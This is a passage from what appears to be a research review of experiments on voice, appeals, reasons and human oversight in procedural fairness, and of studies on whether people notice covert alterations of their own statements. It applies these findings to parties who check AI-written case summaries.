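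Hildreth and colleagues suggest that the uninformed group minded less because they had not expected a say. If so, an asylum applicant who never learns that a summary exists would not resent having no say in it. If a ministry began telling applicants about the summaries without letting them see or correct them, its fairness ratings might fall even though it had become more open.

### When voice fails or backfires

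Folger's research also identified the *frustration effect*, in which people who have their say and then see it ignored can react worse than people who were never asked. This fits the instrumental account, since being consulted raises hopes that the decision then disappoints. If a tenant and a landlord in a dispute each get a comment box and both become more confident of winning, at least one of them will be disappointed.

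Other researchers predict the reverse for people who lose. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, argue that the effect of a fair procedure depends on how favourable the outcome is. Studies in this area often find that procedure matters most to people who did badly, so voice should make people react less negatively to a loss. The second creativity experiment didn't clearly show either pattern. Voice improved people's general reactions to the experiment by about the same amount whether they then won or lost.

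Which tendency prevails may depend on who is listening. *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers*, by Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska, describes several experiments with the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer offers a way to divide some money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Ong, Riyanto and Sheffrin (2012) found that responders settled for less after giving their opinion to the experimenter, who had no stake in the division, but held out for more after giving it to the proposer. Rankin (2003) found that responders who could make requests rejected more offers overall, but were less likely to reject an offer of any given size. They seem to have rejected more offers because the offers were worse, not because they were disappointed after making a request.

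An adjudicator in a rent dispute is like the experimenter, who has nothing to gain, but a benefits office that saves money by refusing claims may look to the claimant more like the proposer.

*Action or opportunity* (Avery, 2000), a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, found that the opportunity to speak predicted fairness ratings but actually speaking did not. Participants spoke more if they were conscientious, were confident in their ability to speak up, or thought it would have an effect. An unused comment box in a correction step could therefore raise perceived fairness without correcting any errors, and the parties who do use it may not be the ones with the worst summaries.

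Avery and Quiñones (2002), in *Disentangling the effects of voice*, studied 102 undergraduates in a simulation of planning an orientation week. Fairness ratings depended on how much opportunity to speak people *thought* they had, over and above how much the experimenters gave them. The lowest ratings came from people who were not invited to speak, felt they had little opportunity, and spoke up a great deal anyway without any effect. An applicant who keeps writing letters to an office with no correction procedure would be in much the same position.

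The decision-maker's manner can also affect how people respond to having a voice. In the two laboratory experiments in *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening*, voice after a decision provoked more negative emotions and a stronger wish to withdraw than voice before it, but only under a confident leader. These outcomes don't directly measure perceived fairness, since someone can be upset by a procedure they still consider fair.

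Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues (2001), in *Culture and Procedural Justice*, argue that people object to having no voice mainly where their culture leads them to expect a voice. They compared cultures by *power distance*, the extent to which people regard inequalities of power as natural. Students in the United States and China read about a new manager who either consulted staff about changes or announced them without consultation, and then rated how committed they would feel to the company. On a 5-point scale, consultation raised the Americans' average from 2.63 to 3.57 and the Chinese students' from 3.27 to 3.60. In a second comparison, on a 7-point scale, it raised the Americans' average from 3.05 to 4.56 and the Mexican students' from 3.80 to 4.81. Participants' own beliefs about deference to authority explained the difference between the American and Mexican increases better than nationality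 did.

The Chinese students also saw less of a contrast between the two managers, which could account for some of the first result. Commitment is also a different measure from perceived fairness. An earlier study by Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), which Brockner and colleagues cite as a conflicting result, found that perceived voice and fairness were correlated equally strongly in cultures with high and low power distance. Both findings could hold if people in more deferential cultures value a hearing as much as anyone but are less inclined to hold it against the institution when they don't get one. In that case, an asylum office that received few complaints from some nationalities could not infer that those applicants thought the procedure was fair.

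### An experiment with money at stake

People can call a procedure fair without giving anything up, so Kleine and colleagues looked at what participants did with their money. They put 264 participants, mostly students, into groups of three. Players X and Y earned a joint pot of 2,000 units by counting zeros on a screen. X did three times as much work at three times the rate, which gave the players reason to disagree about a fair division. Player A, who received a flat payment and so had no stake in the result, then divided the pot.

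In one condition, X could not communicate with A. In a second, X told A what division would be fair, and in a third, X could also add a written message of up to 800 characters. Y could not communicate with A in any condition. Afterwards, X received another 1,000 units and could give some of them to A. X didn't yet know how A had divided the pot, so X chose a gift for each of the 21 possible divisions.

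Averaged over all those divisions, X gave A 103 units when X had no voice, 210 after naming a fair division and 181 after also adding a message. Voice increased the gifts after both favourable and unfavourable divisions, although the difference for the most extreme divisions could have been due to chance. There was no frustration effect with this impartial decision-maker.

Women accounted for nearly all of the increase. Their average gift rose from 107 units to 282 and 232, while men gave about 100 in every condition. Kleine and colleagues had not predicted this difference and treat it as exploratory. If later studies confirm it, it raises a question about the 1990 experiment, in which every participant was a man and voice strongly affected the ratings.

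The players with voice ended up worse off because they gave more away and A awarded them less. The reported earnings imply that A gave X about 1,286 units without voice, 1,183 when X named a fair division and 1,160 when X added a message. Yet X reported much more influence over the decision with voice (5.55 and 4.97 on a scale from 0 to 10) than without it (1.90). Like a party in a real case, X had no way of knowing what A would have awarded if X had kept quiet.

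Fairness ratings also rose, though less consistently than the gifts did. The table compares the average ratings of the procedure across three papers, with each gain given as a share of the scale's range.

| Experiment | Scale | Without voice | With voice | Gain as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lind, Kanfer and Earley: post-decision voice | 1–5 | 2.43 | 3.15 | 18% |
| Lind, Kanfer and Earley: pre-decision voice | 1–5 | 2.43 | 3.70 | 32% |
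| Hildreth and colleagues: first experiment | 1–8 | 6.48 | 6.88 | 6% |
| Hildreth and colleagues: second experiment, both no-voice groups combined | 1–8 | 6.19 | 6.58 | 6% |
| Kleine and colleagues: fair division only | 0–10 | 5.24 | 5.83 | 6% |
| Kleine and colleagues: fair division and message | 0–10 | 5.24 | 7.10 | 19% |

The tasks and questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but the later gains are mostly smaller. The 5.83 in the table could easily be due to chance. When Kleine and colleagues repeated the first two conditions with gifts going to a charity instead of A, voice made no significant difference to any fairness rating, even though X had the same say in the division. Voice didn't increase gifts to the charity either, which suggests that it had made X better disposed towards A rather than more generous in general.

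### Voice in performance appraisals

A manager's rating can affect an employee's pay and promotion, and the two continue to work together afterwards. *Due-Process in Performance-Appraisal* (Taylor and colleagues, 1995) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned pairs of employees and managers to either the existing appraisal system or one modelled on legal due process. Such a system gives employees notice of the standards and a hearing in which they take part, and it requires managers to base their judgement on evidence.

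Employees in the due-process system received lower ratings than the others, but they considered the system fairer and their appraisals more accurate, thought better of their managers and were more inclined to stay. This is strong evidence that a better procedure can make people more willing to accept a worse result, but weaker evidence about voice, because the hearing was only one part of the procedure.

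In that list, accuracy means accuracy as the employees perceived it. Managers reported doing less to distort appraisals in their own interests. The lower ratings would be consistent with this if managers had previously inflated ratings, but managers' own reports are weak evidence of their honesty.

A 1998 meta-analysis of employee participation in appraisals, by Cawley, Keeping and Levy, found that favourable reactions were more strongly related to having a chance to express oneself than to having influence over the result. The comparison rests on a small number of studies, however, and some later work conflicts with it. Bonness and Macan (2006) found that employees who appraised themselves reacted better when the review took their self-appraisal into account. Inderrieden and colleagues (2004) found that self-appraisals with no influence on the rating could provoke negative reactions, which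 is the frustration effect in a setting where people can see what became of their contribution. The much larger meta-analysis by Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues covers 183 studies of justice but doesn't resolve the disagreement, because its subject is fair treatment in general.

Employees' input can also influence ratings even when it is uninformative. In *Can Gender and Race Dynamics in Performance Appraisals Be Disrupted*, Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser studied a multinational company whose managers normally knew how employees had rated themselves. When a disruption made the self-ratings unavailable, the managers' ratings matched them less closely. In a 2025 Harvard Gazette interview, *Why self appraisals may not be best way to judge job performance*, one of the researchers said that a manager who sees a seven from one employee and a nine from another will be influenced by both numbers, whether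 or not they are informative.

This favours people who rate themselves highly, and women of colour gave themselves the lowest ratings in the company. But hiding the self-ratings did not close the gaps between groups, because managers relied on the previous year's ratings instead. A correction step has some protection against this problem if it asks for facts, such as a date on a form, because an official can look those up but can't look up whether somebody deserves a high rating.

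### A second say about one's own words

The tenant has already had some voice before she sees the summary, because she filled in a claim form. Most of these experiments compare some voice with none, so they probably overstate what a correction step would add for her. Comparing a little voice with more is more relevant. In the experiment with money, adding a written message did not increase the gifts. Kleine and colleagues note that Corgnet and Hernán-González (2013) likewise found that people who could chat with their boss for three minutes behaved much like people who could send only a simple statement. In the money experiment, the fairness rating was higher with the written message, 7.10 against 5.83, but with about 30 people in each group, a gap of that size could be chance.

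A correction step also differs from these experiments because people must judge whether someone else has stated their case correctly. Participants in the experiments only put forward an opinion, an argument or a number, and no experimenter varied whether the listener restated it accurately. To test whether accuracy matters, researchers could have everyone submit a claim, then show each person a faithful summary, a summary with a material error or no summary, and let half of each group send comments.

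The relational model suggests that the tenant might take a summary that garbles her claim as a sign that nobody had paid attention, and her fairness rating might fall even if the clerk promptly corrected the error. She can react only to errors she notices, so perceived fairness could fall in cases where the correction step repairs an error and rise in cases where the error remains.

### Sham voice

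Lind, Kanfer and Earley warned that voice can make an unfair procedure look fair. Their post-decision group illustrates the danger, since an authority that wanted better fairness ratings could decide first and consult people afterwards.

Later experiments strengthen the warning. In the creativity contests, the experimenters picked winners at random without grading the entries. People who had filled in the form rated the evaluation as fairer, before learning that it had never taken place. The experimenters explained the deception at the end, and in the first experiment they paid everyone the prize. In the experiment with money, players who had voice rated the procedure as fairer overall, even though it gave the other party to the dispute no voice. Their ratings of how fair it was from Y's point of view were only slightly higher than those of players without voice, and the difference could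 have been chance.

One reply is that people punish those who consult them and then ignore their input. In *Don't Ask Me If You Will Not Listen*, Corgnet and Hernán-González found that subordinates reacted well or badly depending on whether the boss followed their suggestions. This reaction protects people only if they can find out whether their input was used, and the tenant can't see whether the adjudicator read the corrected summary.

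Shapiro and Brett (2005) raised a different objection, which Hildreth and colleagues repeat, that people who speak after a decision often think they may still influence it. The post-decision ratings in 1990 may therefore reflect this mistaken hope more than contentment with speaking when it could not change the decision. That would weaken the case for the non-instrumental account but make the warning more serious, because the authority would have encouraged the false belief behind the higher rating.

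On the relational model, one could also answer that being heard is a real benefit even to someone who loses. This is a good defence of an adjudicator who considers the tenant's correction and rejects it for a reason, but not of one who never opens it, because that adjudicator hasn't shown the tenant the respect she thinks she received.

A scheme could make sham voice harder by sending the tenant a written answer to each request, showing the old and new wording side by side and recording which version the adjudicator used. Her fairness rating would then depend more on how the scheme handled her requests. This would also make the frustration effect more likely, because all tenants whose requests were refused would know it.

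## Experiments on hearings and appeals before an algorithm

In the experiments on voice, a person did the listening, so it isn't obvious that having a say makes a decision fairer when an algorithm makes it. The legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that what distinguishes adjudication is that the affected party takes part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. If a machine can't respond to reasons, that participation is empty, and a hearing before one should do nothing for perceived fairness. Research on how people treat computers suggests otherwise. Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people rate a computer more gently when the request for a rating appears on that computer than when it comes from a person. If people are polite to machines as they are to other people, they may also hold them to the same standards of fair procedure.

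Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, put the question to the American public in two experiments.

### A hearing in front of a machine

In September 2020, 1,710 people, selected to resemble the US population, each read one story in which a 25-year-old called John Smith makes a request and is refused. In one version he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says has a smudged lens. In another he asks for bail after the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third he asks for a lighter sentence after robbing a bank, where a teller died of a heart attack.

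The researchers randomly varied three other things. First, either a human or an algorithm decided, both presented as highly competent. Second, John either had a hearing or did not. In a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm, which could also assess his credibility and emotions. Third, the reasoning was either *interpretable*, meaning that anyone could retrace it like a flowchart, or too complex to describe in simple terms.

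Readers then rated how strongly they agreed that the procedure was fair, on a scale from 1 to 7. Using an algorithm lowered the average rating by 0.466 points, while a hearing raised it by 0.297 and interpretable reasoning by 0.305. The gain from the hearing is about 5% of the scale's range, close to the 6% in the creativity contests of Hildreth and colleagues. The drop from using an algorithm, which Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call the *human-AI fairness gap*, did not differ clearly between the three stories, although one concerned a smudge and another concerned blame for a death.

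The second experiment, in March 2021, had 5,086 participants and used only the bail story. The results were much the same. The algorithm lowered the score by 0.578 points, while the hearing raised it by 0.287 and interpretable reasoning raised it by 0.295. In both experiments, about a fifth of participants could not recall whether John had had a hearing, so the effect on people who were paying attention was probably somewhat larger.

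### What "offsetting" means

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia propose *algorithmic offsetting*, in which extra safeguards make up for the lower ratings that algorithms receive. In the second experiment, the hearing and the interpretable reasoning together raise ratings by 0.582 points, almost exactly as much as using an algorithm lowers them. Readers therefore gave an algorithm with both safeguards about the same rating as a human judge with neither.

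That comparison is generous to the algorithm. The table gives the average ratings from the second experiment across interpretable and uninterpretable decisions, calculated from the published regression estimates.

| Decision-maker | No hearing | Hearing | Gain from hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.592 | 4.947 | 0.355 |
| Algorithm | 4.076 | 4.302 | 0.226 |
| Gap | 0.516 | 0.645 | |

An algorithm that holds a hearing still scores below a human who doesn't, and if both hold one, the gap is no smaller than before. A hearing therefore offsets part of the gap only when the algorithm holds one and the human doesn't. Using hearings this way could make sense where a court can't afford them before human judges but could offer them before a machine, which is the case Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia have in mind. The offset gives no reason to replace a human hearing with an automated one.

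They also conclude that a hearing helps an algorithm about as much as it helps a human, but the data are less clear. In the first experiment, the hearing added 0.471 points before a human and only 0.134 before an algorithm. In the second, it added 0.355 and 0.226. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own. The second experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference as big as the first one's, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. The average of the two differences, weighted by precision, puts the algorithm's shortfall at about 0.17 points, give or take 0.17. Fuller's worry may therefore be partly right, since people seem to value a hearing before a machine, but possibly less than a hearing before a person.

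An offset in the ratings also doesn't measure decision accuracy. John's story has no right answer, so nobody could check whether the hearing led to a better decision. The hearing would have added the same 0.2 or 0.3 points even if the algorithm had misread his nerves as dishonesty.

### Accuracy and being understood

The same readers estimated how often the decision-maker was right, from 0 to 100. They also rated how thoroughly it considered the facts, how well it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia used these answers in a mediation analysis of the fairness gap in the second experiment. Doubts about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap and doubts about thoroughness for 27.3%. Ratings of how well the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12.0%, and ratings of his opportunity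 to voice his arguments accounted for 2.0%.

People who had just read that the algorithm was very accurate evidently didn't quite believe it. If that disbelief explains much of the gap, publishing accuracy figures might narrow it, as the paper suggests. With an AI summariser, the gap could also widen, because a party who finds a mistake in her own summary has new evidence that the system is inaccurate.

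The 2.0% concerns why people rated the algorithm lower than the human. It means they thought John had nearly as much of a say before an algorithm as before a human. Having a say still mattered to them, since the hearing raised the ratings of both.

Mediation analysis has the same weakness here as in the 1990 experiment, although the researchers removed one source of bias by adjusting for how much each reader trusted legal authorities. Readers also rated fairness before they answered the other questions. Someone who had already called the algorithm unfair may then have called it inaccurate to be consistent, in which case the belief about accuracy resulted from the fairness judgement and can't explain it.

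### How far John's case carries over

John's hearing lets him speak, gives the court more information, and has a person or machine assess his credibility and emotions. A reader might approve of letting him speak but find the assessment creepy, at least when a machine does it. A correction step only lets people comment on a text, so its effect could be larger or smaller than 0.3 points.

The comparison group may also make the gain look larger than it is. Readers in the no-hearing condition learned that some people get a hearing but John would not, and they learned what he could have explained at one. They resemble the participants in the creativity contests who knew they had lost a say more than those who had never been told about having one.

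The readers were judging a stranger who had lost. A hearing might add less for winners, who tend to care less about procedure. People who live with a decision may also care much more about its result than a reader does. Gemalmaz and Yin (2024), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, cite an experiment by Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) in which an AI model seemed fairer to those it had favoured. Using a stranger keeps the influence of a person's own outcome out of the ratings, although real parties would feel it.

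Finally, nobody in the story checks the computer's transcript of what John says before the algorithm uses it. If the transcript left out a "not", neither John nor the reader would know. A correction step would come at this point, but the experiments don't include one.

### Reasons for the individual case

Written reasons also affect perceived fairness, and they can help a party correct errors by showing which facts the decision-maker relied on. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, had 4,250 people in Germany rate official decisions on an asylum seeker's request to move to a centre nearer his sister, a mother's application for a bilingual daycare place, and a student's application for a master's course. Either an official had signed the decision letter or its opening sentence stated that the decision was fully automated. Each letter gave one of four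 kinds of reason, or none.

The table shows how much each kind raised the average fairness rating on a 7-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reasons.

| Kind of reason | Example from the daycare letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty formula | The office follows the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | Places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres | +0.34 | +0.48 |
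| Counterfactual | With centres further away, you could have had an offer | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Causal | The centres you chose have no places | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Reasons about the individual case helped automated decisions more than human ones, which narrowed the gap between them. The gap was 0.17 points with a causal reason and 0.21 with a counterfactual one, compared with more than 0.47 in the other conditions. It nearly disappeared for university admission but remained at 0.26 to 0.36 points in the daycare case.

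These gains are several times the size of the gain from John's hearing, though the two papers measured different things. Henning and Langenbach averaged a rating of the outcome with a rating of how appropriately the applicant was treated, and the two ratings were so closely correlated (0.88) that people barely distinguished between them.

The first row of the table is a little alarming, because saying that the office follows the regulations gives the mother no information, yet it made the decision seem fairer. In university admission letters signed by an official, this statement did as well as reasons about the student's own case. The effect is similar to that of sham voice, since an office can get some of the credit for a real explanation without giving one.

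A causal reason can at least expose a mistake. If the daycare letter says the mother's chosen centres are full but lists one she never chose, she can object. This was not tested, because none of the letters contained an error. The reason also comes with the decision, so she would have to appeal to get the mistake corrected.

### The right to appeal

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether a right to appeal makes an automated decision seem fairer. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave 267 people a story in which a bank refuses Kim a loan. In one version, Kim can't contest the refusal. In another, Kim can object and send further information, and the same system reconsiders. In the third, a new person makes a new decision using the information Kim has already supplied. The researchers also varied whether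 the bank explained the refusal, whether a human oversaw the algorithm, and whether Kim wanted the money for a house or a holiday.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure on seven items, each from −3 to 3. Their average rating was clearly higher when Kim could contest the decision, and it was about the same for both kinds of appeal. The largest effect by far was on the item about *correctability*, Leventhal's term for the chance to get a decision changed. Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because the item more or less measures whether an appeal exists, and the participants in the appeal conditions had just read that one did.

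Participants rated Kim's voice at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the first kind of appeal and −0.65 with the second. They rated Kim's influence over the outcome at −1.69, −1.21 and −1.30, respectively. Both kinds of appeal improved the ratings, but all of them stayed well below zero, meaning that participants still disagreed, on average, that Kim had a say.

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal against social media moderation decisions in a large online experiment. According to Yurrita and colleagues, none of these designs improved people's perceptions of fairness.

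One possible explanation is that the questions differed. Scores on a seven-item scale with an item about correctability will rise almost automatically when people can appeal, whereas answers to a broader question about fairness might not. Yurrita and colleagues also asked people to rate overall fairness, and those who rated the procedure highly tended to rate overall fairness highly too. But that correlation doesn't establish that the right to appeal raised the overall rating, and the researchers didn't hypothesize that it would.

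Having a right to appeal is also different from using it. Kim never appealed, so the bank never had a chance to ignore or reject an appeal. Vaccaro and colleagues studied how people experience contesting a decision, and their paper's title quotes a user's remark that suggests how little influence some people thought they had. This would fit Avery's finding that fairness ratings were more closely related to having the opportunity to speak than to speaking.

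The settings differ as well. A loan applicant may accept that a bank has to screen people and dispute only the result, while somebody whose post was removed may reject the platform's right to remove it, which an appeal can't settle. Because the two experiments differ in all these ways, they can't show which difference matters. Still, the low ratings for voice and influence make the two results seem less contradictory.

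Yurrita and colleagues found no sign that explanations made people value the right to appeal more. They had expected an effect because it is hard to contest a refusal without knowing the grounds. People who read that the bank gave Kim no explanation valued the appeal just as much as people who read a detailed one. A right to appeal that Kim would struggle to use therefore improved the bank's ratings as much as one Kim could use well, without helping to get the loan decision right.

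In a preliminary study, they also asked 58 people what they would contest about a refused home loan. Twenty-eight named the factors behind the decision or their weights, and ten objected to the use of AI. A correction step addresses neither complaint. The tenant can use it to restore her missing date, but not to argue that 14 days is too long to wait for a boiler or that an AI system should not have read her form.

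### A human with the last word

Schemes that use AI summaries usually leave the decision to a person, as the American Arbitration Association does. Experiments on this arrangement are therefore closer to the tenant's situation than John's robot judge.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Decisions came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. Participants rated the algorithm as less fair than the human, but this gap disappeared when a human made the final decision with the algorithm's recommendation, even after only minimal scrutiny of it. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, likewise found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human judges but saw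 little difference between human judges and a combination of the two.

In Kim's story, by contrast, human oversight did not change how fair readers found the procedure, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured there being no effect. Oversight slightly lowered the ratings for consistency and lack of bias. The most likely reason is that a bank employee stepped in only when the algorithm's confidence was low, so readers couldn't tell whether anyone had looked at Kim's application, whereas in the 2026 experiments a human made every decision.

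*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies with mixed results. Wang and colleagues found that having a human supervise every algorithmic decision made the process seem no fairer than full automation. Nagtegaal found that human involvement helped with simple tasks, but helped with complex ones only when participants could compare decisions made with and without it. In the paper's own experiment, 223 people answered questions about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. They thought a human working with an algorithm was more able and more benevolent than an algorithm alone, and those who thought the decision-maker was able and honest also tended to think the process was fair. Together, these results suggest that a person who clearly has the final say reassures people more than one who supervises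 in the background, though no single experiment has compared the two.

For the tenant, this means that the AI's role may barely reduce how fair the procedure seems, because a human adjudicator decides. Her fairness rating is also a poor guide to how much the adjudicator does. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of *human-washing*, in which nominal oversight lends legitimacy to a flawed algorithmic process. If people are as satisfied with brief scrutiny as with careful scrutiny, an adjudicator who reads only the summary may seem as fair as one who reads the whole file.

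The combined procedure closed the human-AI fairness gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. An earlier abstract of *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* reports that Black participants rated the combined procedure as less fair than White participants did. Averaging ratings across all participants can therefore hide the doubts of a group that has its own reasons for distrusting the courts.

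These experiments differ from a scheme with AI summaries in an important way, because their algorithms recommended an outcome, and a judge who knows the case can disagree with a recommendation. A summary supplies the facts from which the judge starts, so an adjudicator who has never seen 13 November on the form has no basis for questioning the summary's account of the date.

### People subject to the decision themselves

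In three experiments with 368, 713 and 416 participants, Gemalmaz and Yin had people play small-business owners applying for loans from a bank whose AI model approved or refused each application. Participants started with 600 coins. Each application cost 50 coins and an approval paid 100, and they could apply up to ten times or stop after the first. Before applying, they could pay to try to raise their credit score. In the first experiment, each attempt cost 5 coins and succeeded 44% of the time.

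Some participants dealt with a fair model and others with a biased one. In the first experiment, the biased model approved one group 20 percentage points more often than the other at every credit level. Participants in the disadvantaged group thought the model was less fair, but the bias did not affect their willingness to keep applying or to pay for a better score.

People's behavior can therefore be a misleading measure of fairness. A caseworker can't infer that parties trust the process because they fill in the correction form, since they may think it unfair and still want the money. The incentives in the first experiment also explain part of the result, because the bias was the same size at every credit level and so moving up a level improved both groups' chances by the same amount.

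Participants could change the information the model used about them only by changing the underlying facts. For example, someone with a score of 600 could pay to raise it to 650. The bank's records contained no mistakes, such as a score of 650 recorded as 600, so participants had no errors to correct.

None of these experiments, including those from 2025 and 2026, gave people an AI summary of their own case and let them correct it before a decision. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere, but for now the effect of this step on perceived fairness has to be extrapolated from experiments on hearings, reasons and appeals, which mostly used stories about other people. The basis for extrapolating to accuracy is even weaker, because none of the experiments deliberately included an error that a correction could have removed.

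## Experiments on whether people notice errors in their own statements

Psychologists who study choice and memory have secretly changed what people said or chose, then presented the altered version to them as their own. Because the experimenters know what they changed, they can count how many of these errors people notice.

### Accepting a choice one did not make

*Choice blindness* is the failure to notice that an outcome differs from what one chose. In the first experiment to test this, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants missed 87% of the switches at the time, and that some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected.

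People may not care much which of two strangers is better looking, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, ran the same kind of test on moral and political opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a 9-point scale. Some people rated abstract principles and others rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight terrorism. The first page of the questionnaire had a paper slip lightly glued to it. When participants folded the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of some statements next to the original ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should not monitor email now appeared to strongly agree that it should.

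The experimenter asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. Participants corrected the reversal, or said afterwards that it had felt wrong, for 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had expressed minutes earlier. Participants noticed more reversals when their opinions were extreme, but they still accepted almost a third of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale.

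People might be better at protecting facts, such as the date of the tenant's email, than opinions, which may be partly made up on the spot. They might also be worse at checking text that somebody else wrote. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI-written answers to a question. Four times each, the next page showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as their selection, and asked them to justify it. They noticed 9% of the swaps. The other answer was no longer on the screen, so they could check only against memory. Some wrote justifications that fitted their original choice without ever reporting a problem, so they seem to have remembered something about that choice but not used it to catch the swap. They also had nothing at stake, so a party reading about her own case would probably do better.

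### Checking one's own statement

A witness checking a typed statement is in much the same position as a party checking a case summary. *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2017) describes an experiment by Christianson, Engelberg and Gustafson (2007) in which the experimenter questioned people about a staged crime and made six changes while transcribing their answers. The participants were then asked to look for mistakes. Those who read the transcript aloud found 71.6% of the changes, while those who listened to the experimenter read it found 15%. The gap may arise because a reader can stop and go back over a sentence. The lower figure is relevant in practice because officials read some police and asylum records back to the speaker.

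Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach tested whether people would be better at noticing errors in statements they had typed themselves. They showed 101 people, nearly all students, a film of an assault, which ran for under three minutes, and had them type and print a statement. The experimenter then secretly opened the file and changed up to four details. For example, the bystander's brown hair became red, and an attacker who had pushed the victim into a bus stop now pushed her to the ground. Participants later read the printed statement "as a reminder" and answered questions about ten details, including the altered ones. Nobody told them to look for errors.

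| Delay before rereading | Details altered | Noticed while reading or answering | Including those named afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 82 | 74% | 89% |
| 48 hours | 108 | 75% | 88% |
| One month | 78 | 37% | 54% |

Part of the drop after a month comes from a change in the test. The researchers replaced an alteration about the location with one about how the bystanders left, and participants caught the new one in only 2 of 20 attempts. For the three alterations common to all the experiments, detection rates at the time were 76%, 70% and 47%, based on the published counts. That is still a large fall, although each delay was tested in a separate experiment with different people.

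Forgetting the film can't be the whole explanation. Participants had described at least 97% of the altered details correctly in their original statements, and some missed changes within half an hour. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes a field study in which people tried to identify a stranger they had met from a set of photographs. Those who immediately noticed that the experimenter had switched their choice had identified the stranger no more accurately than those who didn't notice.

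*Deceiving suspects about the content of their alibis* (Sauerland, Mehlkopf and colleagues, 2016) found much lower detection rates. The 90 participants walked around a university building for 15 minutes. On the way, some stole an envelope from a pigeonhole and the others put one there. They then wrote an alibi, supposedly for the police. About three days later, an experimenter read out six passages from each person's alibi, three of them altered, and asked a question about each.

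During the interview, participants noticed 25 of the 270 alterations, or 9.3%, and 70 of the 90 participants noticed none. The experimenters then told them that some people's statements had been altered and asked which of theirs had been, which raised the total share of alterations noticed to 31.1%. Across the three experimental groups, the rates ranged from about 1% during the interview to 36% afterwards.

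People caught 75% of alterations after two days in one experiment and 9% after three days in the other. The format may explain some of the gap, because people read the whole statement for themselves in the first experiment and listened to single passages in the second. This fits the result Christianson and colleagues found. But the alibis also concerned an uneventful walk, and few people would remember the hair colour of everyone they passed, so we can't tell from these two experiments how much of the gap is due to listening.

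### Noticing and keeping quiet

The thieves in the alibi experiment pointed out only one of 87 alterations during the interview, while the two innocent groups pointed out 12% and 14%. After the experimenters said there might be alterations, the thieves identified 26%, which was not clearly different from the innocent groups' rates. Sauerland and colleagues suggest that some thieves had noticed earlier but said nothing, to avoid looking suspicious or inconsistent. The thieves could also have been under more stress and trusted their memories less.

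An honest party may have the same reason to keep quiet. An asylum applicant who fears that any change will look like a new story might let a wrong date stand. The official who gets her confirmation can't tell whether she noticed the error and kept quiet or missed it.

People who do object often blame themselves. Hardly any of the participants in the park suspected a trick, and those who corrected an answer said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. A tenant who sees the wrong date in her summary may likewise assume she put it on the form. She might then write "Sorry, I got the date wrong", and a clerk could think she is trying to change her evidence when she is asking for the summary to match her form. Showing the form to both of them would prevent this misunderstanding.

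Participants seldom objected to unaltered passages. In the three experiments with typed statements, they wrongly suspected 23 details, and in the alibi experiment nine people, a tenth of the sample, each rejected one accurate passage. Still, none of those nine had anything to gain from a change, so even honest people are likely to request some mistaken corrections.

### How a wrong record changes later memory

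A party who misses an error may also start to remember the wrong version. *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (Cochran, 2015) reports an experiment in which 165 students watched a slideshow of a theft and answered ten questions on 15-point scales, such as how tall the thief was. They later saw their answers again, with three of them moved by four points, and answered follow-up questions about them. When they retook the test, their answers to those three questions had moved an average of about one point towards the false version. They repeated their original answer 59% of the time when it had not been altered but only 39% of the time when it had, and 82% of the changes to altered answers were in the direction of the alteration.

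Only 4% of participants specifically mentioned the alterations at the end. As many as 36% showed some sign of suspicion, but that count includes everyone who picked the study's true purpose from a list of four, and about a quarter would do so by guessing. Cochran chose the direction of each alteration at random, so some moved an answer closer to the truth. Participants' memories shifted toward the record whether it was right or wrong.

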